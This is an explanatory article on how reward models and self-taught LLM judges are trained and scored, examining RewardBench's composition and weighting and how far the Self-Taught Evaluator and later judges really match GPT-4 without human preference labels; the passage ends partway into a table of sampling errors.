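# Reward-model benchmarks as evidence for claims about self-taught judges

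## How judges and reward models are trained, used and scored

A self-taught judge is a language model that compares answers to a prompt and picks the better one. It learns to do this from model-generated examples, without human preference labels. Developers want such judges because training a language model takes very many comparisons between better and worse answers, and human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) observe in *Self-Taught Evaluators* that human annotations also become outdated, because they describe the answers of older, weaker models. A good example of a self-taught judge is the one they built at Meta from the open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

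A judge can evaluate finished systems, or it can act as a reward model, whose assessments are used to train another model or select among its answers. Papers on self-taught judges usually support their claims with a single figure, most often accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark. Interpreting that figure requires some knowledge of the data behind it and how it is calculated.

### Preference pairs and scalar reward models

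The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). For the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen answer might be Canberra and the rejected one Sydney. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting language models to human preferences, people read both answers and pick the better one. To make a synthetic pair, a developer prompts a model once for a normal answer and once in a way meant to produce a worse one, then labels each answer according to the prompt that produced it.

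A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number. Developers usually make one from an existing language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or word fragment) into a single score. The labels are comparisons, though, and the model outputs scores, so training needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength and sets the probability that one item beats another at its share of their combined strength. If a is the score of the chosen answer and b the score of the rejected one, and strength is the exponential of the score, then

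P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(a) gives the right-hand form. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

loss = −log P = log(1 + exp(b − a))

When the chosen answer scores two points higher, the model gives it a 0.88 probability of winning, and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. If the rejected answer leads by two points, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Only the difference a − b enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly make just one pass over the pairs,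 because more passes can cause overfitting.

### Judges that write a rationale

A judge reads the prompt and both answers together. Wang and colleagues use RewardBench's instructions, which tell the model to act as an impartial judge and weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, while ignoring the answers' length and order. The model then writes a short comparison, called the rationale, and ends with a verdict of A or B in a fixed format.

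One example in their paper is a question about the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Answers A and B both reach 35 percent with nearly identical working. The judge grades each on five criteria. It gives both full marks on four and scores A one point higher on the fifth because A uses the term "percentage difference" where B uses "percentage calculation".

Such a judge is trained by ordinary next-token prediction on filtered judgments, so it needs no Bradley-Terry loss. For each pair, Wang and colleagues sample 15 judgments from the current model and randomly keep one whose verdict matches the pair's label. If none match, they drop the pair. They then fine-tune the original Llama model on the kept judgments, use the resulting model to generate the next round of judgments, and repeat. The filter checks only the verdict, so a judgment with bad reasoning still passes if its verdict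 matches the label.

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "generative reward model" for a judge whose output helps to train another model. Such a judge takes more compute to run than a scalar reward model because it has to write a paragraph before each verdict.

### Best-of-N and PPO

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models in best-of-N sampling and PPO. In both, the model that produces the answers is called the policy.

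Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged and selects one of its outputs. Suppose a user asks for 17 times 6 and the policy produces four answers: 96, 102 with the working shown, a bare 102, and 112. A scalar reward model scores them −0.8, 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, so the user receives the second answer. A score of 1.5 or 50 for that answer would have led to the same result, because only which answer scores highest matters. A judge that gives letters instead of scores can choose among four answers with a knockout of three comparisons. According to *RM-Bench* (2024), another later benchmark, best-of-N is used mainly for reasoning tasks such as code and math. Developers can also train on the selected answers. In rejection sampling, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it, they rank the sampled answers with a reward model and fine-tune on the top ones.

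PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that changes the policy itself. Take a policy that gives answer A to some prompt half the time and answer B the other half, with a reward model that scores A at 3 and B at 1. The average reward is 2, so A sits one point above average and B one point below. PPO makes A more probable and B less so, in steps of limited size. With the common limit of 0.2, the incentive to raise A's probability disappears once it has grown by a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.60. The policy then answers afresh, its average reward is now 2.2, and the next update starts from there. (A real policy writes token by token and the limit applies to each token. Most set-ups also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from where it began.)

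In PPO, unlike in best-of-N, the size of the gap between two answers' scores matters. A ten-point gap between answers to a prompt changes the policy more than a half-point gap does. The answers also change during training, so after a few hundred updates the reward model is scoring text that the original policy would rarely have written.

PPO needs a numeric reward, so if a judge returns only a letter, its verdict has to be converted to a number, for instance 1 for a win against a fixed reference answer and 0 for a loss. Wang and colleagues tested only pairwise verdicts and left scoring single answers to future work. They suggest using a pairwise judge to build preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

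### What RewardBench contains

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced the benchmark in March 2024 in a launch post, *RewardBench*. Until then, researchers had mostly tested reward models on held-out portions of older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues estimated that accuracy on these portions could reach only 60 to 70 percent because the human annotators disagreed with one another. Several popular newer datasets had no test portion. Lambert's team wanted pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other answer.

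RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections, which its team filtered from 5,123 candidates, according to the benchmark's leaderboard page. Most of the material comes from existing test sets, and the team checked the pairs by hand.

Chat has 358 pairs and is meant to be easy. For 290 of them, the team took prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, and paired a strong system's answers with a weaker one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B or Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B. The other 68 come from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions for which GPT-4 had already graded many models' answers out of ten. In each of these pairs, the chosen answer had a grade of 9 or 10 and the rejected answer had a much lower grade.

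Chat Hard has 456 pairs. Of these, 37 come from MT-Bench, where the chosen answer was graded 7 or 8 and the rejected one 5 or 6. The other 419 come from LLMBar, a test set designed to mislead judges, in which many of the rejected answers are fluent replies to a slightly different instruction.

The Safety category has 740 pairs and tests whether a reward model favors refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. In 200 pairs, the prompt invites dangerous or offensive content, the chosen reply is a refusal from GPT-3.5, and the rejected reply comes from a model without safety training. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, credits these pairs to a dataset named CocoNOT. Another 136 come from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of questions that a responsible model should decline. XSTest supplies 154 pairs in which refusing is right and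 250 in which it is wrong because the request only sounds alarming, such as a question about how to describe an assassination in a novel.

Reasoning is the largest section, with 1,431 pairs. Of these, 984 are programming problems from HumanEvalPack, 164 in each of six languages, with a working solution as the chosen answer and a buggy one as the rejected answer. The two often differ by only a token or two. The other 447 are math problems from OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, which pair a reference solution with a wrong answer generated by a fine-tuned GPT-4.

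Reward models tend to favor longer text, so answer length is a well-known confounder. Lambert and colleagues say they designed the benchmark so that chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, but the leaderboard page's length table shows exceptions. In the AlpacaEval subset that compares GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, the chosen texts average 2,283 characters and the rejected ones 646, counting the prompt. The imbalance is nearly as large in a second AlpacaEval subset. Together the two subsets make up 195 of the 358 Chat pairs, so always picking the longer answer would do well on much of that section.

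### From wins to a score

A scalar reward model scores the two answers separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen answer gets the higher score. For a judge, the pair counts as a win if its verdict favors the chosen answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs won, and guessing yields 50 percent.

Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair has equal weight. RewardBench's code documentation gives the reason: averaging the subsets equally would hand too much credit to tiny ones, such as the 28 easiest MT-Bench pairs. Reasoning departs from this rule. Its score is the mean of math accuracy and code accuracy, so that the 984 code pairs do not swamp the 447 math pairs. The overall score is then

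score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning) / 4

The sections differ in size but count equally toward the overall score, so some pairs affect that score more than others. One Chat Hard pair changes its section's score by 100/456, or 0.219 points, and the overall score by a quarter of that, or 0.055. One code pair changes code accuracy by 100/984, or 0.102 points. Code accuracy makes up half of the Reasoning score, which makes up a quarter of the overall score, so the overall score changes by 0.013 points.

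| Part of the benchmark | Pairs | Effect of one pair on the four-section score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 0.070 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 0.055 |
| Safety | 740 | 0.034 |
| Reasoning, math | 447 | 0.028 |
| Reasoning, code | 984 | 0.013 |

A judge gains a little over half a point by getting ten more Chat Hard pairs right, but it would need to get about 43 more code pairs right to gain as much.

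The original formula had a fifth section, Prior Sets, made of about 17,000 pairs from four older preference datasets. It counted half as much as the others, so the total was the four other section scores plus half the Prior Sets score, divided by 4.5. Lambert and colleagues say they halved its weight because the data was noisy and the tasks were unclear. According to the leaderboard page, full weight would also have let developers raise their scores by training on the matching training sets.

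All models score low on the older Prior Sets, so including them lowers a strong model's total. GPT-4 (the January 2024 preview) scored 95.3, 74.3, 87.2 and 86.9 on the four main sections and 70.9 on Prior Sets, which gives a total of 85.9 without Prior Sets and 84.3 with them. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 76.1 without them and 75.4 with them. Published tables mix the two formulas because models without a Prior Sets result get the four-section mean. Wang and colleagues report a four-section mean of 88.3 for their judge, but the totals they print beside it for GPT-4 (84.3) and their starting model (75.4) include Prior Sets. The comparable four-section means are 85.9 and 76.1.

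A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, but a judge compares both at once, so its verdict can depend on which comes first. RewardBench shuffles the order at random. When Wang and colleagues fixed the order, their final judge scored 85.5 with the chosen answer always first and 91.1 with it always last. They recommend reporting the average, 88.3. Position-consistent accuracy is stricter and counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, Llama-3-70B-Instruct without further training averaged 65.5 percent over the two orders, but its position-consistent accuracy was 56.5 percent.

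### What accuracy on fixed pairs leaves out

Accuracy is how often a model ranks two given answers the way the label does. It doesn't reflect the size of the gap between their scores. A reward model that scores every chosen answer 0.1 above the rejected one and a model that scores it 5 above both get 100 percent, and a narrow miss counts the same as a wide one. Lambert and colleagues plotted the raw scores of the reward models they tested and found very different distributions, few of them close to a bell curve. Some of the leading models, such as Starling, separated chosen from rejected answers more widely than others did. Lambert and colleagues left open which distribution works best for reinforcement learning. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a judge's stated reason is the real one.

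RewardBench's answers are also fixed, and many come from systems of 2023 or earlier, such as Alpaca 7B and Guanaco 13B. But a reward model in use has to rank whatever the current policy writes, often several very similar attempts by one model. LMArena's post *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* makes this objection to curated pairs in general, and argues that pairs made by altering a good answer do not represent what a reward model meets during training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper behind that post, lists RewardBench as having no verified RLHF outcomes, meaning that nobody had checked its scores against the quality of policies trained with those reward models. Lambert and colleagues had noted the same gap in their RewardBench paper, and wrote that their first experiments with best-of-N and PPO were under way.

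## The claim that self-taught judges match GPT-4 without human labels

In August 2024, Wang and colleagues presented the Self-Taught Evaluator, a judge trained without human preference labels, whose RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3. They wrote that it outperforms GPT-4 and other common judges and matches the best reward models trained on labeled data. Several later papers make similar claims, some of them about models that judge answers about images. The strength of the claim depends on the details of the training method and on how the scores are interpreted.

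### The Self-Taught Evaluator recipe

The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between real users and ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, sort the prompts into categories such as coding, summarization and creative writing. They kept the 20,582 prompts that Mixtral classified as reasoning, because they expected these to be hard.

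Mixtral then wrote two answers to each prompt. The first was an ordinary attempt, which became the chosen answer. For the rejected one, Mixtral used the prompt and the first answer to write a closely related prompt with a different meaning, then wrote a good answer to that. For example, if a user asks what an 80-euro jacket costs after a 25 percent discount, the chosen answer gives 60 euros. Mixtral might change the discount to a price rise and write an equally clear answer that gives 100 euros. That answer is wrong for the original prompt, so the pair is labelled without anyone reading it. Nobody checks the chosen answer either, so the label stays the same even if Mixtral makes an arithmetic error there.

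A simpler method is to ask the model directly for a bad answer. Wang and colleagues tried this on the same prompts, and the resulting judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the modified-prompt method. They don't explain the difference, but a deliberately bad answer is probably too easy to spot.

Next, the current model judges each pair up to 15 times, with the two answers in random order, and the pair is kept if at least one verdict matches the label. This filter is lenient. A model that favors the labeled answer only one time in five still has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.8^15) of matching the label at least once. So the filter mostly removes pairs on which the model almost always disagrees with the label, and some of the rationales that pass will come from lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues also kept equal numbers of "A is better" and "B is better" judgments so that the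 judge could not learn to prefer a position.

Every round starts again from the seed model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Mixtral produced the judgments for the first round. As the judge improves, its judgments match more of the labels, so Wang and colleagues expected more pairs to pass the filter each round. Over five rounds, the RewardBench score rose from 83.9 to 86.0, 87.5, 87.7 and 88.3.

### Later judges of the same kind

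Two more papers from Meta keep the WildChat pairs but change the training. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) built a judge called EvalPlanner, which writes an evaluation plan from the prompt alone, then applies the plan to the answers and gives a verdict. In one example, the prompt asks for a pub's name and type from a short text. The plan is to check that the answer includes both, that they match the text, and that the answer adds nothing else.

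EvalPlanner's training set has 17,588 of the WildChat pairs and 4,141 new ones from MATH, a set of competition problems with reference solutions. Mixtral attempted each MATH problem several times, and each pair consists of an attempt with the correct final answer as the chosen answer and one with a wrong final answer as the rejected one. For every pair in the training set, the model writes five plans and carries out each of them eight times, four times in each order of the answers, which gives 40 judgments. The model is first fine-tuned on correct judgments. Two rounds of DPO then train it to prefer judgments with the right verdict over those with the wrong verdict, so EvalPlanner also uses wrong judgments, which Wang and colleagues discarded.

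*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses EvalPlanner's pairs but replaces DPO with reinforcement learning. In its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the judge writes a group of judgments on the same pair. Each judgment gets a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and training makes judgments above the group's average more likely. If three judgments out of four are right, the average is 0.75, so the right ones are 0.25 above it and the wrong one is 0.75 below. If all four are right, they all equal the average, and the judge learns nothing from the pair. In a variant meant to reduce position bias, the judge gets the reward only when it is right with the answers in both orders. Another variant rates one answer at a time from 0 to 10, which Wang and colleagues had left to future work. It trains on the same pairs and gets its reward when the chosen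 answer is rated higher.

All three recipes treat the label that a pair received at its construction as the correct verdict. None of them grades the rationale.

The claim has since spread to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, to write the answers, alter some of them and judge the pairs. For open questions, the model describes an image and then changes details, for example turning modern skyscrapers of 40 to 50 stories into colonial buildings of 10 to 15. For questions with short answers, it makes 16 attempts. If at least five attempts agree on the most common answer, that answer becomes the chosen one, and a different answer drawn at random becomes the rejected one.

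Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that this judge often outperforms larger models, including GPT-4o. Their results table only partly supports this. On VL-RewardBench, a test set for vision-language judges, the judge averages 0.538, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.536) but well below GPT-4o (0.624). It beats GPT-4o in one of the benchmark's three categories, general prompts, by 0.503 to 0.491. It trails GPT-4o in every category of a second test set, Multimodal RewardBench.

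The newest claim of this form is from October 2026. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a scalar reward model rather than a judge. They left a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, unchanged and trained only a small scoring layer of a few thousand weights on top of it. The layer learns to score a caption from the web above an altered copy, for example one in which a red fence is changed to a blue one. The largest version beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench and is about level with it on two other benchmarks.

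### The headline scores on one scale

The scores that Wang and colleagues report suggest that the self-taught judge beats GPT-4 by 4.0 points and its seed model by 12.9. Leaving out Prior Sets for all three systems reduces the lead over GPT-4 to 2.4 points, before any allowance for sampling error, and the gain over the seed only slightly, to 12.3. The same correction applies to other systems that Lambert and colleagues list with a Prior Sets result.

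| System | Printed score | Four-section mean | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (seed) | 75.4 | 76.1 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, round 5 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, majority of 32 judgments | 88.7 | 88.7 | 96.9 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 82.5 |
| Judge trained on HelpSteer2 labels, round 1 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
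| Judge trained on HelpSteer2 labels, round 4 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| Scalar reward model trained on HelpSteer2 labels | 88.8 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| ArmoRM (scalar reward model) | 89.0 | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 84.3 | 85.9 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 92.3 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 |

The 88.7 comes from majority voting, in which the judge writes 32 judgments on each pair and the most common verdict counts. Voting adds 0.4 points for 32 times the work. The Self-Taught Evaluator is only 0.2 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it clearly beats only one of the two big commercial judges in the table.

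For the comparison with human labels, Wang and colleagues trained a second judge from the same seed on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 human annotations. Their introduction compares its score of 85.6 with the self-taught judge's 88.3, but the first score is from one round of training and the second from five. After one round each, the judge trained on human labels leads by 85.6 to 83.9. After four rounds, which the paper also reports, the self-taught judge leads by 87.7 to 87.0. Synthetic pairs therefore seem to start out behind human labels and end up slightly ahead.

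The type of model matters at least as much as the labels. Nvidia used HelpSteer2 to train a scalar reward model from a Llama 3 model of the same size, and it scored 88.8, which is 3.2 points more than the one-round judge trained on the same dataset. The self-taught judge matches this scalar model to within half a point, but it doesn't match ArmoRM, a scalar reward model with only 8 billion parameters. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, ArmoRM learned from about a million preference pairs. It led the open models in Lambert and colleagues' paper, but Wang and colleagues leave it out of their table. Its printed score of 89.0 includes Prior Sets. Without them it scores 90.8, which is 2.5 points more than the self-taught judge.

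Scores for the same model also differ between papers. Wang and colleagues report 82.2 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Saha and colleagues report 84.0. Nearly all of this 1.8-point difference comes from Safety, where the scores are 76.3 and 82.8 respectively. Neither overall score includes Prior Sets. A 2.4-point lead over GPT-4 is not much larger than the difference between the two papers.

### Where the gain comes from

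Dividing each section's change by four gives its share of the overall gain.

| Section | Share of the gain over the seed | Share of the lead over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Chat Hard | +6.3 | +2.5 |
| Safety | +5.6 | +1.1 |
| Reasoning | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Total | +12.3 | +2.4 |

Almost all of the improvement over the seed is in Chat Hard and Safety. The Reasoning score barely changes, although every training prompt came from the reasoning category. The judge's Reasoning score peaked at 83.9 in round 3, and its final score of 81.0 is well below GPT-4's 86.9.

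The self-taught judge's lead over GPT-4 depends heavily on the Chat Hard section, where many rejected answers reply to a slightly different instruction, much like the rejected answers in the judge's training pairs. If the two had tied in that section, GPT-4 would lead overall by a fraction of a point.

The claim that the self-taught judge "outperforms GPT-4" also depends partly on RewardBench giving its sections equal weight, although Reasoning has about three times as many pairs as Chat Hard. Weighting each section's score by its number of pairs gives 86.0 for the self-taught judge and 86.1 for GPT-4, which is effectively a tie. Wang and colleagues did nothing unusual in weighting the sections equally, since that is the benchmark's own rule.

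### Two more benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also tested the judge on human votes from MT-Bench, leaving out ties and averaging over both orders of the answers. The seed agreed with the human voters 77.8 percent of the time, the round-5 judge 78.9 percent (79.5 with voting) and GPT-4 79.1 percent. The judge is on par with GPT-4, but the seed was only 1.3 points behind. Between rounds the score moved up and down by as much as 1.5 points, and in round 4 it was 77.5, lower than the seed's. Because the seed did nearly as well as GPT-4 before training, this benchmark provides little evidence about whether the training worked.

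HelpSteer2 offers better evidence of a real gain. On its validation pairs, average accuracy rose from 65.5 to 71.0 percent, and position-consistent accuracy rose from 56.5 to 60.6 percent. The self-taught judge had not trained on HelpSteer2, so its training did improve its agreement with human raters on other data. The 5.5-point gain in average accuracy is less than half the gain on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues give no GPT-4 result on these pairs, so the results support the claim that the judge is better than the seed model but don't test whether it matches GPT-4.

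### What "without human labels" means

The claim is true in the narrow sense that nobody compared two answers and recorded a preference for the Self-Taught Evaluator to learn from. The later recipes also train without such preferences. Wang and colleagues word the claim narrowly too, saying they used no human-annotated preferences "in the training loop". But all of these projects used human work elsewhere.

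| Recipe | Prompts or source material | Starting model | Who wrote the answers | Other human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator | WildChat users | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Mixtral | None |
| EvalPlanner | WildChat users, MATH problems | Llama-3.1 or 3.3-70B-Instruct | Mixtral | MATH answer key |
| J1 | Same as EvalPlanner | Llama-3.1-8B or 3.3-70B-Instruct | Mixtral | MATH answer key |
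| Lin and colleagues | Images and questions from existing datasets | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct | The starting model | None in the main version |
| Li and colleagues | Captions from the web | Qwen3-VL Instruct | People, then automatic edits | Labeled benchmark used to pick a layer |

The starting model matters most, because Meta had already tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on human preferences before Wang and colleagues began. They acknowledge as a limitation that the method needs a capable seed model already "reasonably aligned" to human preferences. The other recipes also start from instruction-tuned models. None of these papers tests the method on a model trained only to predict text, so they can't show that a judge could acquire its standards without any earlier training on human preferences.

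A side experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how much the seed model contributes. They trained judges for one round on pairs from different sources and scored them by section. Pairs made from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, raised the Safety score from 69.2 to 79.4. Coding pairs raised it to 85.3, and the usual reasoning pairs to 84.2. Human preferences specifically about harmless answers did only a little better, at 87.0. School math contains no information about which requests a model should refuse. Most likely, Llama had already learned this from human preferences during Meta's tuning, and practice in writing judgments helped it apply them. Some of the gain may also come from the judge getting used to the format.

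The word "self-taught" needs a similar qualification. Mixtral wrote all the pairs, and it also wrote the judgments for the first round, which brought 7.8 of the 12.3 points gained. Mixtral's help does not seem to have been essential, though. In a separate experiment, Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated the synthetic data itself and scored 83.5 after one round of training, nearly the same as the 83.9 with Mixtral. Lin and colleagues use no second model at all.

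The MATH answer key is human input, but it records which final answer is correct, not which response someone preferred, so it is still accurate to say that EvalPlanner and J1 use no preference labels. Such keys exist only for problems with known answers, so the method can't be copied to open-ended prompts. To test how much the keys help, Lin and colleagues sorted their model's attempts by the datasets' correct answers in one version of training and by the majority answer in another. The majority version did better by 8.6 percent on average in VL-RewardBench's reasoning category and by 9.5 percent on visual questions in Multimodal RewardBench, partly because more of its pairs passed the filter. This suggests that their model, at least, did not need an answer key.

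Prompts written by people determine what the judge is trained on, but they still seem the least troubling item in the table. Companies that run chatbots collect them anyway, and a prompt alone doesn't show which answer is better.

Li and colleagues are the most explicit about what their claim covers. They say it concerns the training data, and that they don't count one labeled benchmark as evidence of transfer because they used it to choose which layer of the model to read. However, people wrote the captions they treat as the good answer in each pair.

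The Self-Taught Evaluator shows that human preference labels add little at the last stage, when a capable, already tuned model learns to judge. Wang and colleagues mixed HelpSteer2 labels with synthetic pairs in different proportions. After one round, the best mixtures scored 85.8, compared with 85.6 for the labels alone and 83.5 for the synthetic pairs alone. They also fine-tuned a model on the human labels first and used it to generate the judgments for later rounds, but this did not clearly beat training on synthetic pairs alone. These results could save labeling work for a developer who already has a good instruction-tuned model.

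### GPT-4 as a moving comparison

The GPT-4 in Wang and colleagues' table is a preview version from January 2024, which was a reasonable choice in August of that year. The two later OpenAI models that Lambert and colleagues list, the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 (85.1 on the four main sections) and the GPT-4o of May (84.7), both scored slightly lower than the January preview. Developers also commonly used GPT-4 to judge other models, so matching it with an open model mattered in practice.

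That comparison dated quickly. In January 2025 Saha and colleagues listed GPT-4o at 86.7. Whitehouse and colleagues later reported 87.1 for OpenAI's o1-mini and 90.6 for DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 had no special training as a judge and beat the Self-Taught Evaluator by more than two points. Self-taught judges improved over the same period, with EvalPlanner at 93.9 and J1 at 93.3, so the general approach kept up with the models of early 2025 even though the original judge did not. (Saha and colleagues list the Self-Taught Evaluator itself at 90.0, a later figure than the 88.3 in the original paper.)

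By December 2026 the January 2024 preview is nearly three years old and far behind current models, yet researchers still compare their judges with models of its generation. The commercial judges in the main table of Li and colleagues' October 2026 paper are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. The paper also includes a more demanding comparison, between the trained scoring layer and Qwen3-VL, the model it was built on. On a third benchmark, MMRB2, Qwen3-VL scored 64.6 when prompted as an ordinary judge, and the scoring layer scored 59.9. A reward model can therefore match GPT-4o and still judge worse than the model it is built on, though in this case it is much cheaper to run.

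The 12.3-point gain over the seed model holds up better than the claim of matching GPT-4, because it compares a model before and after training and doesn't depend on other companies' later releases. The GPT-4 claim is meaningful only with a date and a version number, and in 2026 it no longer implies that a judge is among the best available.

### From a score to a conclusion

Papers on self-taught judges usually point beyond the score, to the idea that developers can use such a judge where they would otherwise pay for human labels or for a commercial model's judgments. To get from a RewardBench result to that conclusion, one has to accept several premises:

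1. The judge learned without human preference labels. For the recipes above this holds for the judge's own training data, but not for the model it started from.
2. It scores as high as GPT-4 or as reward models trained on human labels, or higher, when all the scores follow the same formula.
3. The scores still discriminate, meaning that a difference of a few points reflects a difference in judging ability rather than chance, labeling errors or a ceiling that all good judges have reached.
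4. The training data did not resemble the test, either through shared prompts and answers or because the same procedure produced both sets of pairs.
5. The gains carry over to other benchmarks, with harder prompts and with answers from newer models.
6. Higher accuracy gives better policies, so a model trained or steered with the more accurate judge turns out better.

Not every use of the judge requires all of these premises. A developer who only wants to rank finished systems doesn't need the last one, and somebody who already pays for human labels may not care about the first. But anyone who wants to use the judge as a reward model needs the last premise, and the original papers offer little support for it. Wang and colleagues report only how accurately their judge evaluates answers, and Saha and colleagues leave using theirs in RLHF to future work.

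## When benchmark scores stop separating good judges

A lead of two or three points on RewardBench is evidence of better judgment only if the benchmark can still detect differences that small. Researchers began to doubt that it could as more reward models passed 90, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that the scores have begun to saturate. But wrong labels and disagreement between people can also stop scores from rising, and are easy to mistake for saturation.

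### What saturation means

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score that seems attainable. If the top scores are that close but not near the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better model could still pull ahead. By the paper's measure of saturation, 29 of the 60 benchmarks rated high or very high.

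Wrong labels lower the score a perfect judge can get. If 5 labels in 100 are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95, and a judge can reach 98 only by matching at least three of the wrong labels.

Disagreement between people has a similar effect, even when no label is a mistake. Suppose 70 percent of users prefer answer A to answer B, and the label records the vote of one user picked at random. A judge that picks A matches the label 70 percent of the time, and no judge can do better. Collecting more votes per pair would help, but rechecking the labels wouldn't.

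This probably holds scores down on PPE-Preference, a benchmark made from human votes on chatbot answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 64.7 for GPT-5 in thinking mode, 62.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 60.4 for a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro beats that small model by more than five points on both of the other benchmarks in the study, so its two-point lead here reflects the votes more than the judges' abilities. However, Liu and colleagues report 79.8 for a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. If that result is genuine, the highest achievable score is above what the other results suggest, and general-purpose models may not share the voters' tastes.

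### The top scores since 2024

ArmoRM led the open models in Lambert and colleagues' 2024 paper with a score of 89.0. By mid-2025, INF-ORM, a scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters, held the record at 95.1. That July, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters scored 97.8. Across these three models, the error rate fell from about one pair in nine to one in 20, then to one in 45. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found the last jump hard to believe on a benchmark that already looked saturated, and suspected contamination.

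Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index gives a rough idea of how crowded the top had become. It divides the gap between first and fifth place by the gap's standard error to get R, then takes exp(−R²), so a value near 1 means the leaders are indistinguishable. They deliberately use a large standard error, based on the square root of the number of test items, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. The five best RewardBench scores in Liu and colleagues' main table, excluding Skywork's new models, run from 93.9 to 95.1, and one of them belongs to EvalPlanner. These scores give an index of 0.93, which counts as very high saturation.

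Adding the two best Skywork-Reward-V2 models lowers the index to 0.41, which counts as moderate. The index treats the highest observed score as the ceiling, so one or two outliers can make a crowded benchmark look useful again, whether or not their scores were obtained honestly. Similarities among the models also contributed to the crowding, apart from any ceiling. According to Liu and colleagues, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

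RewardBench 2, the harder successor, left more room at the top of the scale. The best model in *RewardBench 2* scored 84.1, and the Skywork model that scored 97.8 on the original benchmark scores 86.5 on the new one. Results from 2026 are hard to compare with these scores because researchers have changed the format. RewardBench 2 originally asked judges to pick the best of four answers, so guessing gives 25 percent. Lai and colleagues used pairs, where guessing gives 50 percent, and their commercial judges bunched between 90.1 and 93.4. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-answer item into three comparisons. Some papers still use the original RewardBench, for example *RightDiff* (November 2026).

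### The sampling error of the 88.3

RewardBench is one sample of the comparisons a judge might face. With a different 2,985 pairs of the same kind, every score would come out slightly different. For a section with n pairs and accuracy p, the standard error, or typical size of this chance variation, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Wang and colleagues give only a combined Reasoning score for the Self-Taught Evaluator, so the figures below assume the same accuracy on math and code.

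| Section | Pairs | Self-Taught Evaluator | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
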